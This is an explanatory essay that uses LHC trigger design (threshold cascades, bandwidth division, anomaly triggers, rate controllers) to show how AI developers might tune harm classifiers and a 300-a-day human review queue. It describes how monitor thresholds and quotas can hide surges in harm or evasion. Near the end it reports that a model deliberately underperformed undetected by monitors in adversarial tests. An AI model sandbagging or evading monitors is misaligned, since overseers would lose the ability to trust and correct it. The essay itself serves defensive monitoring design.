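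The method tightens the system at the tier with the smallest slope, where removing false alarms loses the least recall, and loosens it at the tier with the largest slope. If the slopes differ, the developer can improve the system by loosening the tier with the larger slope and tightening the other. At the best combination of thresholds the slopes are equal, so removing one more false alarm loses the same recall at either tier.

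In the table, removing about 280 false flags loses 9.5 correct ones if we raise the second threshold and 9 if we raise the first. These losses are nearly equal, and the further we raise either threshold, the more correct flags we lose for each false one removed. Raising both a little should therefore work better than raising only one. Suppose the first tier passes on 91% of harmful outputs and 0.66% of harmless ones, and the second passes on 85.5% of the harmful outputs it receives and 0.33% of the harmless ones. The second tier then reads about 66,000 outputs, and the reviewers receive about 296 flags, 78 of them for harmful outputs.

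That is only two more harmful outputs a day than either single change. The gain can be larger when the original thresholds are further from the best combination. Luo (2005) reports in *Optimization Design of Cascaded Classifiers* that tuning all the thresholds jointly greatly improved Viola and Jones's face detector.

With two tiers, a developer can try every combination of thresholds on stored scores. A hundred possible thresholds for each tier make 10,000 pairs. The developer would keep the pairs that yield about 300 flags, as on the CMS contour lines, and compare their recall. To include pairs with a more lenient first tier, it must also run the second tier on a sample of the outputs that the first currently rejects. More sophisticated methods add little. Zellinger and Thomson's method improved on a fine-grained search by an average of 2% for series of three or more models, and its advantage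 shrinks as the series gets shorter.

A shortage of known harmful outputs is a more serious limit. If a developer measures recall on 100 of them and finds 76%, the standard error is about four percentage points. The developer can't reliably distinguish a pair of thresholds that finds 76 from one that finds 78, and the best-scoring pair out of 10,000 may rank first by luck. Among pairs with similar recall, it makes sense to choose the one that uses the least computing.

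The filters themselves can be tuned jointly, as well as their thresholds. In *End-to-end optimisation of HEP triggers*, Clarke Hall, Xiotidis and colleagues (2026) simulated a jet trigger modelled on the one that ATLAS plans for the upgraded LHC. It compresses the calorimeter data, removes noise, groups the energy into jets and corrects their measured momentum. They trained one version step by step, with a separate goal for each step, and another with all the trainable steps optimised together for the final selection. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the jointly trained single-jet trigger caught 50% of events from the main process that produces pairs of Higgs bosons, compared with 14% for the version trained step by step. The jointly trained noise filter let more noise through than the separately trained one, but weakened that noise enough to separate signal from background better.

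All of these steps belong to a single hardware trigger, so the result does not show how much a developer would gain by adjusting the thresholds of two separate tiers. It does suggest training a probe to work well with the rest of the system. A probe that feeds a reasoning model does not have to be the most accurate classifier on its own, as long as it passes on harmful outputs the model can recognise and removes harmless ones the model would wrongly flag.

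## Dividing the budget among kinds of harm

An AI developer usually runs separate classifiers for different kinds of harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and misbehaving agents. Each classifier has its own threshold, and together the thresholds determine how many of the 300 daily reviews go to each kind of harm. Physicists likewise have to divide their recording capacity among hundreds of selection rules, which serve research groups with different aims.

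### How a trigger menu shares the rate

From 2015 to 2018, the High-Level Trigger at CMS typically had about 600 rules in its menu. *Performance of the CMS high-level trigger during LHC Run 2* (2024) gives a rough breakdown of the output. A third went to searches for new particles and a third to measurements, including those of the Higgs boson. The last third went to B physics, the study of particles that contain a bottom quark, and to rules for checking how well CMS reconstructs objects such as electrons and jets.

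ATLAS physicists allocate the rate according to the experiment's physics goals, as *Performance of the ATLAS tau trigger in Run 3 and future prospects* (2026) explains. Most of the rate goes to broad rules that many analyses can use, such as one for a single electron above about 25 GeV. ATLAS adds narrow rules for studies the broad ones don't cover. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance* gives an example from 2022 in which rules for electrons accepted 270 events a second, rules for muons 290, and rules for jets about 950.

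In the run that ended in 2018, ATLAS used about 15% of its output for "support" triggers, which collect events for measuring recall and estimating background rather than for making discoveries. Test items that an AI developer puts in the review queue are a similar overhead.

Narrow rules can use lower thresholds. CMS can accept less energetic electrons if the rule also requires several energetic jets, because few background events contain both. Similarly, a developer could flag an output with a moderate biology score if the user has also tried to evade the safeguards.

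### Counting flags that satisfy several rules

An event that satisfies three rules is still only one event, so a menu's output is smaller than the sum of its rules' rates. Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis (2025), in *DECADE*, measure the cost of a new rule by its unique rate:

unique rate = rate of the menu with the rule − rate of the menu without it

CMS reports three rates for each research group. The total rate covers every event that the group's rules select. The pure rate covers only rules that no other group uses. For the shared rate, CMS divides the rate of each common rule equally among the groups that use it.

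The table applies this accounting to invented flag counts. The biology classifier flags 100 outputs a day, the cybersecurity classifier 150 and the agent classifier 80. The cybersecurity and agent classifiers flag 30 of the same outputs, in which an agent has broken into a computer without permission.

| Category | Total | Pure | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cybersecurity | 150 | 120 | 135 |
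| Agent misbehaviour | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Sum | 330 | 270 | 300 |

Only the shared column adds up to the number of outputs the staff read. The pure column shows how many fewer outputs they would read if a classifier were switched off. For example, the agent classifier flags 80 outputs, but switching it off would spare the staff only 50, because the cybersecurity classifier would still flag the other 30.

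These figures assume that one person reviews each output for both kinds of harm. If separate specialist teams read their own flags, the 30 outputs flagged for both harms take 60 reviews. CMS accepted similar duplication when it copied some events into more than one data set. The shared rates in its 2018 menu added up to 1,530 events a second, but it stored 1,640, counting the copies.

### LHCb's automated division

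LHCb, another experiment at the LHC, mainly studies particles that contain bottom or charm quarks. Its first tier is software that cuts 30 million crossings a second to about 1 million. *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger* (Evans, Fitzpatrick and Horswill, 2025) describes a program that divides this output among 80 channels, each a kind of particle decay that physicists want to study. The program adjusts 16 thresholds, which control 35 selection algorithms. Because two broad algorithms serve most of the channels, physicists can't tune each channel separately.

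For any set of thresholds, the program calculates a loss, which it tries to make as small as possible:

loss = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (1 − *r*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)²

Here *r*ᵢ is the recall for channel *i*, which the program measures as the share of simulated events that pass at least one of the algorithms an analysis of that channel would use.

The best achievable recall, *m*ᵢ, is the recall the channel would have if LHCb devoted the entire output to it. Dividing by *m*ᵢ adjusts for channels that are difficult to detect. For example, a channel that has a recall of 15% and can reach at most 20% has three quarters of what is possible, so its loss is the same as that of a channel that has 75% and can reach 100%.

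Squaring makes the program favour the channels that are furthest from their best recall. Raising a channel from 50% to 60% of its best recall reduces the loss by 0.09, while raising one from 90% to 100% reduces it by 0.01.

The weight *w*ᵢ expresses the channel's importance, and LHCb usually sets it to one.

If the output *R* exceeds the limit *L*, the program multiplies every channel's recall by *L*/*R*. With a limit of 1 million events a second and an output of 1.25 million, a recall of 80% counts as 64%. LHCb would get the same recall if it discarded the excess at random. Once the output exceeds the limit, looser thresholds therefore help a channel only if they raise its recall by a larger percentage than they raise the output.

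### The search and its results

The program first finds each channel's best recall by tuning the thresholds for that channel alone. It then uses Adam, an algorithm also used to train neural networks, to search for the thresholds that minimise the combined loss. At each step, Adam estimates how the loss responds to a small change in each threshold, then moves all 16 thresholds in the direction that reduces the loss. Each step requires calculating the loss 96 times.

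Such a search can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Halfway through, the program therefore restarts from its current thresholds and steers away from the region it has already explored. At the end, it rounds the thresholds to a grid of permitted values and tries neighbouring combinations. The grid is coarse because finer adjustments would fit statistical noise in the test data, even with 9 million recorded events for estimating the output and about 100,000 simulated events per channel for estimating recall.

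LHCb previously used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions. In the new comparison it was about 30% faster than Adam and more consistent, but its average result was slightly worse. Evans and colleagues chose Adam partly because it can start from earlier thresholds, so a small change in the cap is more likely to produce similar ones, whereas the genetic algorithm often found very different ones. An AI developer would also have reason to prefer gradual changes, because reviewers would see a familiar mix of flags from week to week.

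LHCb used the resulting thresholds to collect data in 2024. Bottom-quark channels kept an average of 93% of their best achievable recall, and charm channels 79%. Charm decays are so common, and produce such slow particles, that higher recall would take up a lot of the output. The program raised recall by an average of about 30% for bottom-quark channels and 70% for charm compared with thresholds physicists chose by hand, while accepting 200,000 fewer events a second. The size of these gains depends on how good the hand-chosen thresholds were, and Evans and colleagues describe those only as defaults from before the program existed.

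Some channels still had low recall. One particle decays into two photons, which leave no tracks, so its recall rises very slowly as the thresholds loosen. The squared loss gives more weight to channels with low recall, but not enough to justify the share of the output budget this one would need.

The program can also estimate how much a larger budget would help. Increasing the cap by half, from 800,000 to 1.2 million events a second, raised recall by about 30% on average.

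### Two kinds of harm, 300 reviews

To use LHCb's method, an AI developer would measure recall on a separate set of known harmful outputs for each kind of harm, with reviews capped at 300 a day. The loss would have one term each for biology, cybersecurity and agent misbehaviour.

Two categories are enough to show how the choice of objective affects the result. Suppose that 50 of the invented stream's 100 harmful outputs each day concern cybersecurity and 50 concern biology. Within each category, the staff read the flags in order of their scores. After *n* reviews, the recall is:

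cybersecurity: 1 − exp(−*n*/50)

biology: 1 − exp(−*n*/200)

Both curves rise quickly at first and then flatten, because the best flags are reviewed first. Harmful outputs are easier to find in cybersecurity, where the first 50 reviews catch 63% of them, than in biology, where it takes 200 reviews to reach the same share.

| Objective | Reviews: cybersecurity, biology | Recall: cybersecurity, biology | Harmful outputs found |
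|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of reviews | 150, 150 | 95%, 53% | 73.9 |
| Highest total recall | 115, 185 | 90%, 60% | 75.2 |
| LHCb's objective | 97, 203 | 86%, 64% | 74.7 |
| Equal recall | 60, 240 | 70%, 70% | 69.9 |

Total recall is highest when the next review is equally likely to find a harmful output in either category. At 115 and 185 reviews, that chance is about 10% in both. A single queue ranked by probability of harm would produce the same division without quotas, if the scores are calibrated across the categories.

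LHCb's objective compares each category's recall with the recall it could reach if it received all 300 reviews, which is 99.8% for cybersecurity and 77.7% for biology. The division that catches the most harmful outputs in total gives cybersecurity 90% of its highest possible recall and biology only 78%. LHCb's objective moves 18 reviews to biology, which changes these figures to 86% and 82%. This lowers the total by only half a harmful output a day, because small changes to the division make little difference near the highest total. Requiring equal recall would lower it by more than five a day.

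The objectives can diverge much further when one kind of harm is rarer. If biology had 5 harmful outputs a day instead of 50 and its recall curve stayed the same, the division that finds the largest number of harmful outputs would be 208 reviews for cybersecurity and 92 for biology. LHCb's objective would still give 97 and 203, because it depends only on recall. A developer can therefore use LHCb's objective without estimating how common each harm is, which is often hard. But the developer may then assign two thirds of its reviews to a category that hardly ever occurs.

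### What each objective values

Maximising the total makes sense if a missed output does about the same damage in every category. Physicists have good reason not to treat events this way, because the statistical error of a measurement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of events. A channel that loses half its events has an error about 40% larger, but one that loses all of them yields no measurement.

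Harm from missed outputs mostly adds up, which favours using the total as the objective. However, a category with very low recall may attract people who want to misuse the model, and a developer that is unsure which of two harms is worse may prefer not to neglect either. LHCb's objective offers some protection against both problems.

The choice of objective matters more when the harms differ in severity. Suppose a harmful biology output does ten times as much damage as a cybersecurity one. To find as much expected damage as possible, the developer should give cybersecurity 23 reviews and biology 277. If biology is more than about 18 times as severe, cybersecurity should get none. With LHCb's objective and a weight of 18 for biology, cybersecurity still gets 50. It gets some reviews however large the weight, because biology would reach its best achievable recall with all 300, and moving a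 few of them to cybersecurity would hardly change biology's squared loss.

A weight in LHCb's formula therefore does not measure severity. A developer that wants to minimise expected damage should rank flags by severity times probability, as before. If it also wants to keep watching every category, it can reserve a minimum number of reviews for each and use the ranking for the rest. LHCb similarly gives a few algorithms a fixed rate that the program does not tune.

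The choice of categories can also weight the budget implicitly. *The LHCb Trigger and its Performance in 2011* (2012) reports that LHCb used no explicit weights and emphasised its main goals by including more channels for them. *Design and performance of the LHCb trigger and full real-time reconstruction* (2018) says that by the next run, the collaboration was setting weights in advance to favour its priorities. Most weights are now back at one, so the choice of channels again matters a lot. If an AI developer splits cybersecurity into malware, phishing and break-ins but keeps biology as one category, it roughly triples the weight of cybersecurity, perhaps without intending to.

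At LHCb, the physics planning group and analysts from the research groups helped to choose the channels, so people whose work would suffer from a poor allocation had a say in it. The potential victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon have no such role at an AI company, and the teams that build the classifiers may favour the category they work on. Senior staff who are accountable for all the harms should therefore set the weights, ideally with advice from outside experts on how severe each harm could be. They can then use the optimisation to see the trade-offs of each choice, for example that requiring at least 50 cybersecurity reviews means finding fewer biology cases.

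### A share for the unexpected

All of these methods divide the budget among known categories. Physicists worry that new particles may produce events that no existing rule covers, and *GELATO* (Sugizaki, 2025) cites the lack of discoveries so far as a reason to suspect that the usual thresholds miss them. CMS has therefore added two triggers that select events for being unusual, AXOL1TL and CICADA, and ATLAS has added one, GELATO.

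They use versions of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The one in Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis's study takes in the momenta and directions of up to six jets and four photons, reduces all this to three numbers, and expands them again. Because three numbers can't hold every detail, the network learns during training to preserve the patterns that occur most often. It rebuilds typical events well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score measures the error:

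score = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)²

where *x*ᵢ are the original values and *x*ᵢ′ the rebuilt ones. For example, if the network turns the values 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 into 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the score is 0.01 + 0.01 + 1.44 = 1.46, nearly all of it from the third value. According to Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, AXOL1TL has used this score since its 2025 update. Earlier versions ran only the compressing half of the network, which takes less hardware, and calculated a score from the compressed numbers.

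CMS trains both of its networks on zero-bias events, so neither needs a description of what to look for. AXOL1TL reads the particle candidates that Level-1 has reconstructed. CICADA reads the pattern of energy in the calorimeters before reconstruction. This gives it information that AXOL1TL lacks, but requires a larger system.

In 2024, AXOL1TL selected 4.2 billion CMS events at its medium threshold. Other Level-1 rules also accepted most of them, but 738 million, or 17%, were unique to the anomaly triggers. Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that these unique events took up less than 1% of the Level-1 rate.

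*Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) shows that the unique events lie below the ordinary thresholds, such as the one for total jet energy. Such an event might contain a rare combination of several jets and a muon, none of them energetic enough to satisfy a rule by itself. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) estimates that adding AXOL1TL at 1,000 events a second raised Level-1's recall by 46% for a hypothetical decay of the Higgs boson into four bottom quarks.

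A stricter threshold does not increase the share of selected events that the ordinary rules miss. At AXOL1TL's strictest setting, that share was only 5%. The network scores high-energy events as highly anomalous because they are rare, but the ordinary rules already select them.

Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis propose replacing the single threshold for all events with one that depends on the energies the ordinary rules use, so that the anomaly trigger accepts the same share of background at every energy. In their simulation, both versions added 1,350 unique events a second, but the correction raised the share of the anomaly trigger's selections that were unique from 83% to 95%. The corrected trigger also caught many more low-energy pairs of photons.

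GELATO applies the idea at both tiers. Its Level-1 network is meant to add 500 events a second, and a second autoencoder, in the High-Level Trigger, reduces these to 10 a second, about 0.3% of ATLAS's output budget. Addepalli (2026), in *R&D Monte Carlo Sample Request towards a GELATO Analysis*, reports that GELATO has run at its target rates in 2026.

It is too early to say whether the reserved share will lead to a discovery. CMS has yet to draw physics conclusions from its unique events. In a separate search of recorded data, five anomaly-detection methods found no significant sign of a new particle. In simulated tests, the methods were more sensitive than a search that did not select on jet structure, but less sensitive than one designed for the particular signal.

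### Unusual AI outputs

An AI developer could likewise train an autoencoder on the activations from ordinary traffic and send reviewers the outputs whose activations it reconstructs worst. Most would be harmless, such as a poem in Welsh or a long list of chess moves, and the method could miss a well-written phishing email because it looks much like any other email. Most unusual collisions are background too, but physicists can store a million of them for later analysis, whereas each output sent to review takes up a person's time.

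Suppose the developer reserves 5% of the budget, or 15 reviews a day, for unusual outputs, and that one in 1,000 of these is harmful in a way that no classifier covers. This would already be 100 times the prevalence of harm in the whole stream. Reviewers would find one of these harmful outputs about every 67 days, but they would no longer review the 15 lowest-ranked ordinary flags each day. If one in ten of those flags is harmful, as in the two-category example, reviewers would miss about 100 harmful outputs of known kinds for each one they find that no classifier covers.

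That could still be worthwhile, because a discovery can lead to a new classifier. If that classifier finds one extra harmful output a day, it makes up for the loss in 100 days. The developer also needs far fewer examples than a physicist does. A reviewer may recognise a new kind of harm from one output, whereas CMS needs large samples and statistical analysis because a single collision almost never proves that a new particle exists.

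A reasoning model could make the reserved share much more productive. If it read the 1,500 most unusual outputs each day, about 1.5 of them would be harmful at the same prevalence. If half of those were among the 15 it passed on, reviewers would find about three harmful outputs every four days instead of one every 67 days. GELATO's second tier narrows the selection in a similar way, but it looks for events that are unusual in the more detailed data, while a reasoning model can assess whether an output could hurt someone. But the model may fail to recognise the new kinds of harm that the reserved share is meant to catch. To reduce that risk, the developer could fill a few of the 15 places with unusual outputs that the model hasn't screened.

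The correction for energy could also be adapted to AI outputs by setting separate thresholds for each language and range of document lengths. With a single threshold, rare languages and very long documents would probably fill the reserved share. With separate thresholds, the filter could select the same proportion of outputs from each group, choosing those that are unusual for their group.

Before committing any reviews, the developer could test the detector on a known harm. Vami describes such a test at CMS, in which physicists applied an anomaly-detection method to recorded data without telling it which events contained top quarks. The method found a clear top-quark signal. A developer could give the detector no labels for cyberattacks, then check how many known cyberattack outputs it ranks among the most unusual. If it ranks hardly any of them there, there is little reason to expect it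 to find a harm that nobody has thought of, and the 15 reviews would be better used on ordinary flags.

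## Holding the number of flags steady

A threshold that yields 300 flags a day this month may yield 200 or 500 next month, because the number of flags depends on the traffic as well as the filter. At the LHC, trigger rates fall within hours as the beams weaken. Physicists loosen the trigger in steps to compensate, and some have tested software that adjusts it continuously. An AI developer could use similar software, but holding the number of flags steady could hide a sudden increase in harm.

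### Why trigger rates fall

The LHC runs in fills, in which operators inject protons, accelerate them and keep the beams colliding, typically for several hours. The beams steadily lose protons, so each crossing produces fewer collisions as the fill goes on. Less energy reaches the calorimeters, and fewer events exceed a fixed threshold. *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* shows that the total Level-1 rate falls almost in proportion to the number of collisions per crossing. If the number of collisions halves and nobody changes the trigger, nearly half of its capacity of 100,000 accepts a second goes unused.

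Recall can also fall, because the total jet energy in an event includes energy from the other collisions in the same crossing. Early in the fill, this extra energy lifts some signal events over a threshold they would fall below later.

Part of the solution is to keep the collision rate steady. In some fills before 2019, operators did this for a while by periodically adjusting the focusing of the beams. For the run that began in 2022, they planned to do it for up to ten hours per fill. According to *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3*, these long steady periods make the average output rate almost equal to the peak, compared with about two thirds of the peak in the previous run.

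### Changing the prescales during a fill

CMS prepares several sets of prescales in advance, each tuned to accept 100,000 events a second at a particular beam intensity. Operators start with a strict set and switch to a looser one only when the rate it would produce has dropped below the limit.

At ATLAS, software suggests a set of prescales that matches the measured intensity, and the person on shift has to confirm it. A screenshot in *Operation of the ATLAS Trigger System in Run 2* shows a table of such sets, each covering a range of intensity only about 3% wide. Operators can change prescales during a run, but they have to start a new run to change an algorithm's settings. They can still lower a threshold mid-run by switching on a looser rule, if the menu already contains one. ATLAS does this for B physics towards the end of a fill.

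CMS used the same approach on a large scale in 2018 to collect decays of particles containing a bottom quark, which often produce a muon. *Measurement of B meson production fraction ratios in proton-proton collisions* (2026) attributes the campaign's success partly to the Level-1 capacity and computing time that become free as a fill goes on. According to *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment*, the Level-1 muon threshold fell in steps from 12 to 7 GeV as the average number of collisions per crossing fell from about 38 to 19. With both tiers' thresholds at 7 GeV, CMS recorded about seven times as many events per collision as with both at 12 GeV. The campaign collected 11.9 billion events, about three quarters of which contained the intended particles.

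### A controller for one threshold

*Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (Emami, Tosciri and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a controller that adjusts the threshold automatically. The tests used public CMS data from 2016, including 1.99 million zero-bias events from a single run of more than 16 hours. They covered two triggers, one that selected events by their total jet energy and an anomaly trigger like those at CMS and ATLAS. The target for each was 100,000 accepts a second, or one crossing in 400.

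The controller processes the events in batches of 20,000. After each batch, it calculates the error *e*, the observed rate minus the target, and changes the threshold *u* by:

Δ*u* = *K*ₚ *e*(*t*) + *K*_d [*e*(*t*) − *e*(*t* − 1)]

The first term depends on the size of the error, and the second on how much the error has changed since the previous batch. The constants *K*ₚ and *K*_d determine how strongly the controller reacts to each. Suppose they are 0.2 and 0.1 GeV per thousand events a second (invented values). If the rate was 10,000 events a second below the target in the last batch and is 20,000 below it now, the controller lowers the threshold by 4 GeV because of the error and another 1 GeV because the error is growing.

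Controllers of this kind often have a third term, based on the sum of all past errors. Emami and colleagues left it out because it made no significant difference, probably because the formula gives the change in the threshold, so the threshold already accumulates past errors. The second term brought only a modest improvement.

Random variation limits how closely the controller can hold the rate. At one accept in 400, a batch of 20,000 events contains about 50 accepts, with a standard deviation of about seven. The measured rate therefore varies by about 14% from batch to batch even when nothing has changed. A trigger that processes 40 million crossings a second would not have this problem.

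Compared with a fixed threshold, the controller increased the total number of signal events that passed the trigger by up to about 70% with simulated background and up to 25% with real CMS background. The signals, top-quark pairs and a hypothetical decay of the Higgs boson, were simulated in both cases. Nobody has yet used the controller to run a detector.

The comparison also overstates the controller's advantage, because the fixed threshold suited the start of the run and never changed. Operators at ATLAS and CMS already loosen their menus several times during a fill, so the gain over their current practice would be smaller, especially when the beams are steady.

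In *Learning to Trigger*, Ding, Emami and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network that learns by trial and error which threshold changes earn the highest reward. The reward increases when the rate stays within a tolerance and when recall for the two signals improves, and large threshold changes are penalized. A hard limit also restricts how far the threshold can move in one step.

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, reports that on the same CMS run the network kept the jet-energy trigger within the tolerance 99% of the time and the anomaly trigger 69% of the time, compared with 43% and 41% for the simpler type of controller. The steadier rate came with a drop of about two percentage points in recall for the Higgs decay on the jet-energy trigger. Ding and colleagues' own abstract gives somewhat different results, with improvements in stability of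 40% and 25% and a 1% gain in recall.

### Several thresholds at once

When several triggers share a budget, Emami and colleagues choose among the possible combinations of thresholds with a cost function, which the controller tries to make as small as possible. The simplest version is:

cost = |*R* − *L*| / 4,000 + (1 − *r*) / 0.05

Here *R* is the total rate, *L* the target of 100,000 events a second, and *r* the recall on simulated signals. The two divisors set the trade-off the physicists will accept, in which missing the target by 4,000 events a second adds as much to the cost as losing five percentage points of recall. A pair of thresholds that accepts exactly 100,000 events a second with a recall of 80% has a cost of 4.0. A pair that accepts 102,000 with a recall of 83% has a cost of 3.9, so the controller would choose it.

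A second version reserves half of the rate for events that only the anomaly trigger selects, and also requires 90% recall on top-quark pairs. Even a controller with perfect knowledge of the next batch could not always meet all these requirements. A third version penalises computing time, assuming that the High-Level Trigger takes four times as long to process an event from the anomaly trigger. In simulation, this shifted the selection towards the jet-energy trigger without a significant loss of recall. An AI developer could penalise reviewers' time in the same way.

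The practical controller adjusts both thresholds by searching a small grid of values around the current pair and averaging the best results from the last five batches. It performed almost as well as the controller with perfect foresight. The search would become much slower with hundreds of rules, because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

### Keeping AI flags at 300 a day

AI traffic changes for several reasons, though less predictably than a beam declines. The mix of users differs between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. New uses can also change the number of false alarms, because some harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Google's windowed probe, for example, wrongly flagged security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary short requests. If security questions grew from 2% to 4% of the traffic, the probe would raise about 15% more false alarms.

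A new model can have a larger effect on the number of flags. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a developer switched models and its flags fell by half, a threshold that used to produce 300 flags a day would produce 150, and half of the review capacity would go unused.

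If reviewers can wait until the end of the day, the developer doesn't need a controller and can send them that day's 300 highest-scoring outputs, whatever the traffic was like. A controller is useful when flags have to reach reviewers within minutes or hours, before the rest of the day's outputs have been scored.

Such a controller should react slowly. Even if traffic is steady, a daily total of 300 flags has a standard deviation of about 17, or 6%. Hourly totals average 12.5 flags with a standard deviation of 3.5, or 28%, so a controller that responded strongly to each one would mostly be reacting to random variation. The developer can prepare thresholds in advance for predictable changes, such as quiet nights, as CMS does with its prescales. For a new model, the developer can replay stored tasks before the launch. The controller then only has to correct the remaining forecast errors.

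### When harm surges

The main objection to a fixed quota is that the amount of harm can change suddenly. In physics, the probability that a collision produces a Higgs boson does not depend on the trigger, and signal events make up a tiny part of the trigger rate. Tripling the LHC's Higgs boson production would add only about two events a second to the 100,000 that Level-1 accepts. Changes in the trigger rate are therefore almost no evidence about the signal, and physicists can safely cancel them out.

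A sudden spike in how often a rule flags events at the LHC may be electronic noise. ATLAS's Auto-Prescaler program cuts back the rules most sensitive to noise when their rates jump, and restores them when the spike is over. ATLAS and CMS also keep stricter versions of their main rules ready in case rates get too high. An AI monitor that responded this way to a wave of cyberattacks would reduce its coverage of them while they were happening.

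Suppose the prevalence of harm in the invented stream triples, from 100 to 300 harmful outputs a day. The thresholds that gave about 585 flags a day would now give about 757. The table starts instead from the stricter second threshold, which fits the reviewers' capacity. The rates in the last column are invented.

| | Ordinary day | Surge, same threshold | Surge, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|
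| Harmful outputs in the stream | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Second tier: recall, false positive rate | 80%, 0.22% | 80%, 0.22% | 70%, 0.1% |
| Flags | 296 | 448 | 300 |
| Harmful outputs among the flags | 76 | 228 | 200 |
| Harmful outputs missed by the filters | 24 | 72 | 100 |

The controller raises the threshold just when more review is needed. Recall falls from 76% to 67%, and the filters miss four times as many harmful outputs as on an ordinary day.

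Still, if the staff can't review more than 300 flags, raising the threshold is the right decision. Reading a random 300 of the 448 flags would find only about 153 harmful outputs, compared with 200 under the controller. The danger is that the workload looks the same as on any other day, so nobody realises the team needs help.

### Noticing the surge

A developer can use the threshold as an alarm. If the controller has to raise it sharply to hold the flags at 300, something in the traffic has changed. But the threshold is a raw score, which is hard to interpret, so it may be better to count how many outputs exceed a second, fixed threshold each day, without sending the extra ones to reviewers. In the example, this count would jump from 296 to 448, a rise of about nine standard deviations.

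The reviewers' verdicts help identify the cause. In the surge, two thirds of the flags are harmful, compared with about a quarter on an ordinary day, a difference that should be obvious after a few dozen reviews. If harmless security questions raise the count to 448 instead, the controller again raises the threshold. If this lowers the second tier's recall to 75%, about 71 of the 300 flags (24%) are harmful, slightly less than usual.

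Small or slow increases are harder to spot. If prevalence rises by 20%, the fixed threshold produces only about 15 more flags a day, which is within normal variation. The developer should therefore compare weekly or monthly averages with a fixed baseline, because comparing each day with the previous one would miss a gradual rise.

The developer can also limit how far the controller may raise the threshold without approval. Ding and colleagues limit the size of each step, but that would only slow the controller down, so an AI monitor would also need a limit on the total change. A person would have to decide whether to go past that limit and accept lower recall or find more reviewers, much as the ATLAS operator has to confirm a new set of prescales.

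### Making room for more reviews

An alarm helps little if nobody is available to read the extra flags. CMS had some spare capacity in its second tier. *Performance of the CMS high-level trigger during LHC Run 2* estimates that the computing farm could have handled about 130,000 events a second, against a target of 100,000. An AI developer could create spare capacity by training staff from other teams to review flags and calling them in when needed.

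During a surge, going from 300 to 448 reviews would find about 28 more harmful outputs. That is about one for every five extra reviews, compared with about one for every 30 on an ordinary day. Reserve staff are therefore more useful during a surge, although they may be slower or less accurate than the regular team. Without them, lowering the threshold would only lengthen the queue.

The developer could also exempt the most severe kinds of harm from the quota. Suppose 60 of the 300 daily flags concern biological weapons, and the developer fixes the threshold for these and lets the controller adjust only the others. If the biology flags triple to 180, all of them still reach a reviewer, and the other categories get 120 reviews instead of 240. Physicists similarly leave the main physics rules unprescaled and cut back the calibration rules.

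The exemption must be narrow. If most categories are exempt, the controller has little left to adjust, and if biology flags alone exceed 300, only more reviewers can help. A harmless surge in biology flags, such as one caused by a new course with thousands of students, could also use up reviews meant for other categories. The developer should quickly check a sample of the extra flags before they displace flags from other categories for long.

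### When people and models adapt

A monitor can also change the behaviour it is meant to detect. People whose requests it blocks may reword them or go elsewhere, and a new model may behave in ways the monitor's designers did not anticipate. If harmful outputs receive lower scores as a result, the old threshold yields fewer flags, and the controller lowers the threshold until there are 300 again. Reviewers then find less harm among the flagged outputs, as they would if harm had become rarer.

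OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received half as many serious flags as its predecessor, but OpenAI also found it harder to monitor. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it. The drop in flags could therefore reflect better behaviour, worse detection, or both.

Better behaviour is probably a large part of the explanation. Most of the evidence for evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and the company found no sign that the model hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But a developer that sees only the number of flags and the threshold can't distinguish better behaviour from evasion, because both measures depend on the monitor's scores.

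## Estimating what the filters missed

To tell whether a model is behaving better or evading the filters, a developer has to estimate how many harmful outputs the filters reject. This is the difficult part of measuring recall, because recall depends on the number of wanted items that nobody saw. At the LHC the rejected events no longer exist, so physicists record some collisions at random, simulate the signals they hope to find, and study events that a different rule has saved. An AI developer can keep the rejected text, but harmful outputs are so rare that searching the text for them is hardly easier.

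### Collisions recorded at random

CMS collects its zero-bias sample with random triggers that require only a filled bunch, as Emami and colleagues explain. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance* describes a different method. When Level-1 finds an electron or photon candidate above 15 GeV, the ATLAS zero-bias trigger records the crossing that happens about 90 microseconds later, after the protons have gone once around the ring. The candidate has no influence on that later crossing. But fuller bunches produce more candidates, so the sample includes each pair of bunches in proportion to how many collisions it produces, which purely random timing would not achieve. ATLAS keeps about 10 of these events a second.

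Nearly every zero-bias event is background, so the sample shows how often a proposed rule would accept background. CMS used 2022 zero-bias data this way to set thresholds for its rules for particle showers in the muon detectors. The sample is almost useless for measuring recall. If one Higgs boson is produced per second among 40 million crossings, a sample of 10 random events per second would include one about once in 46 days of continuous collisions.

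A random sample also contains few of the energetic events that most rules select. To predict rates, ATLAS therefore records an "enhanced bias" sample, which deliberately includes a larger share of them. According to *Operation of the ATLAS Trigger System in Run 2*, recording it takes about an hour at 300 events a second and yields around a million events. Each event gets a weight that reverses the oversampling. For example, if ATLAS kept one in 1,000 events of a common kind, each would count as 1,000.

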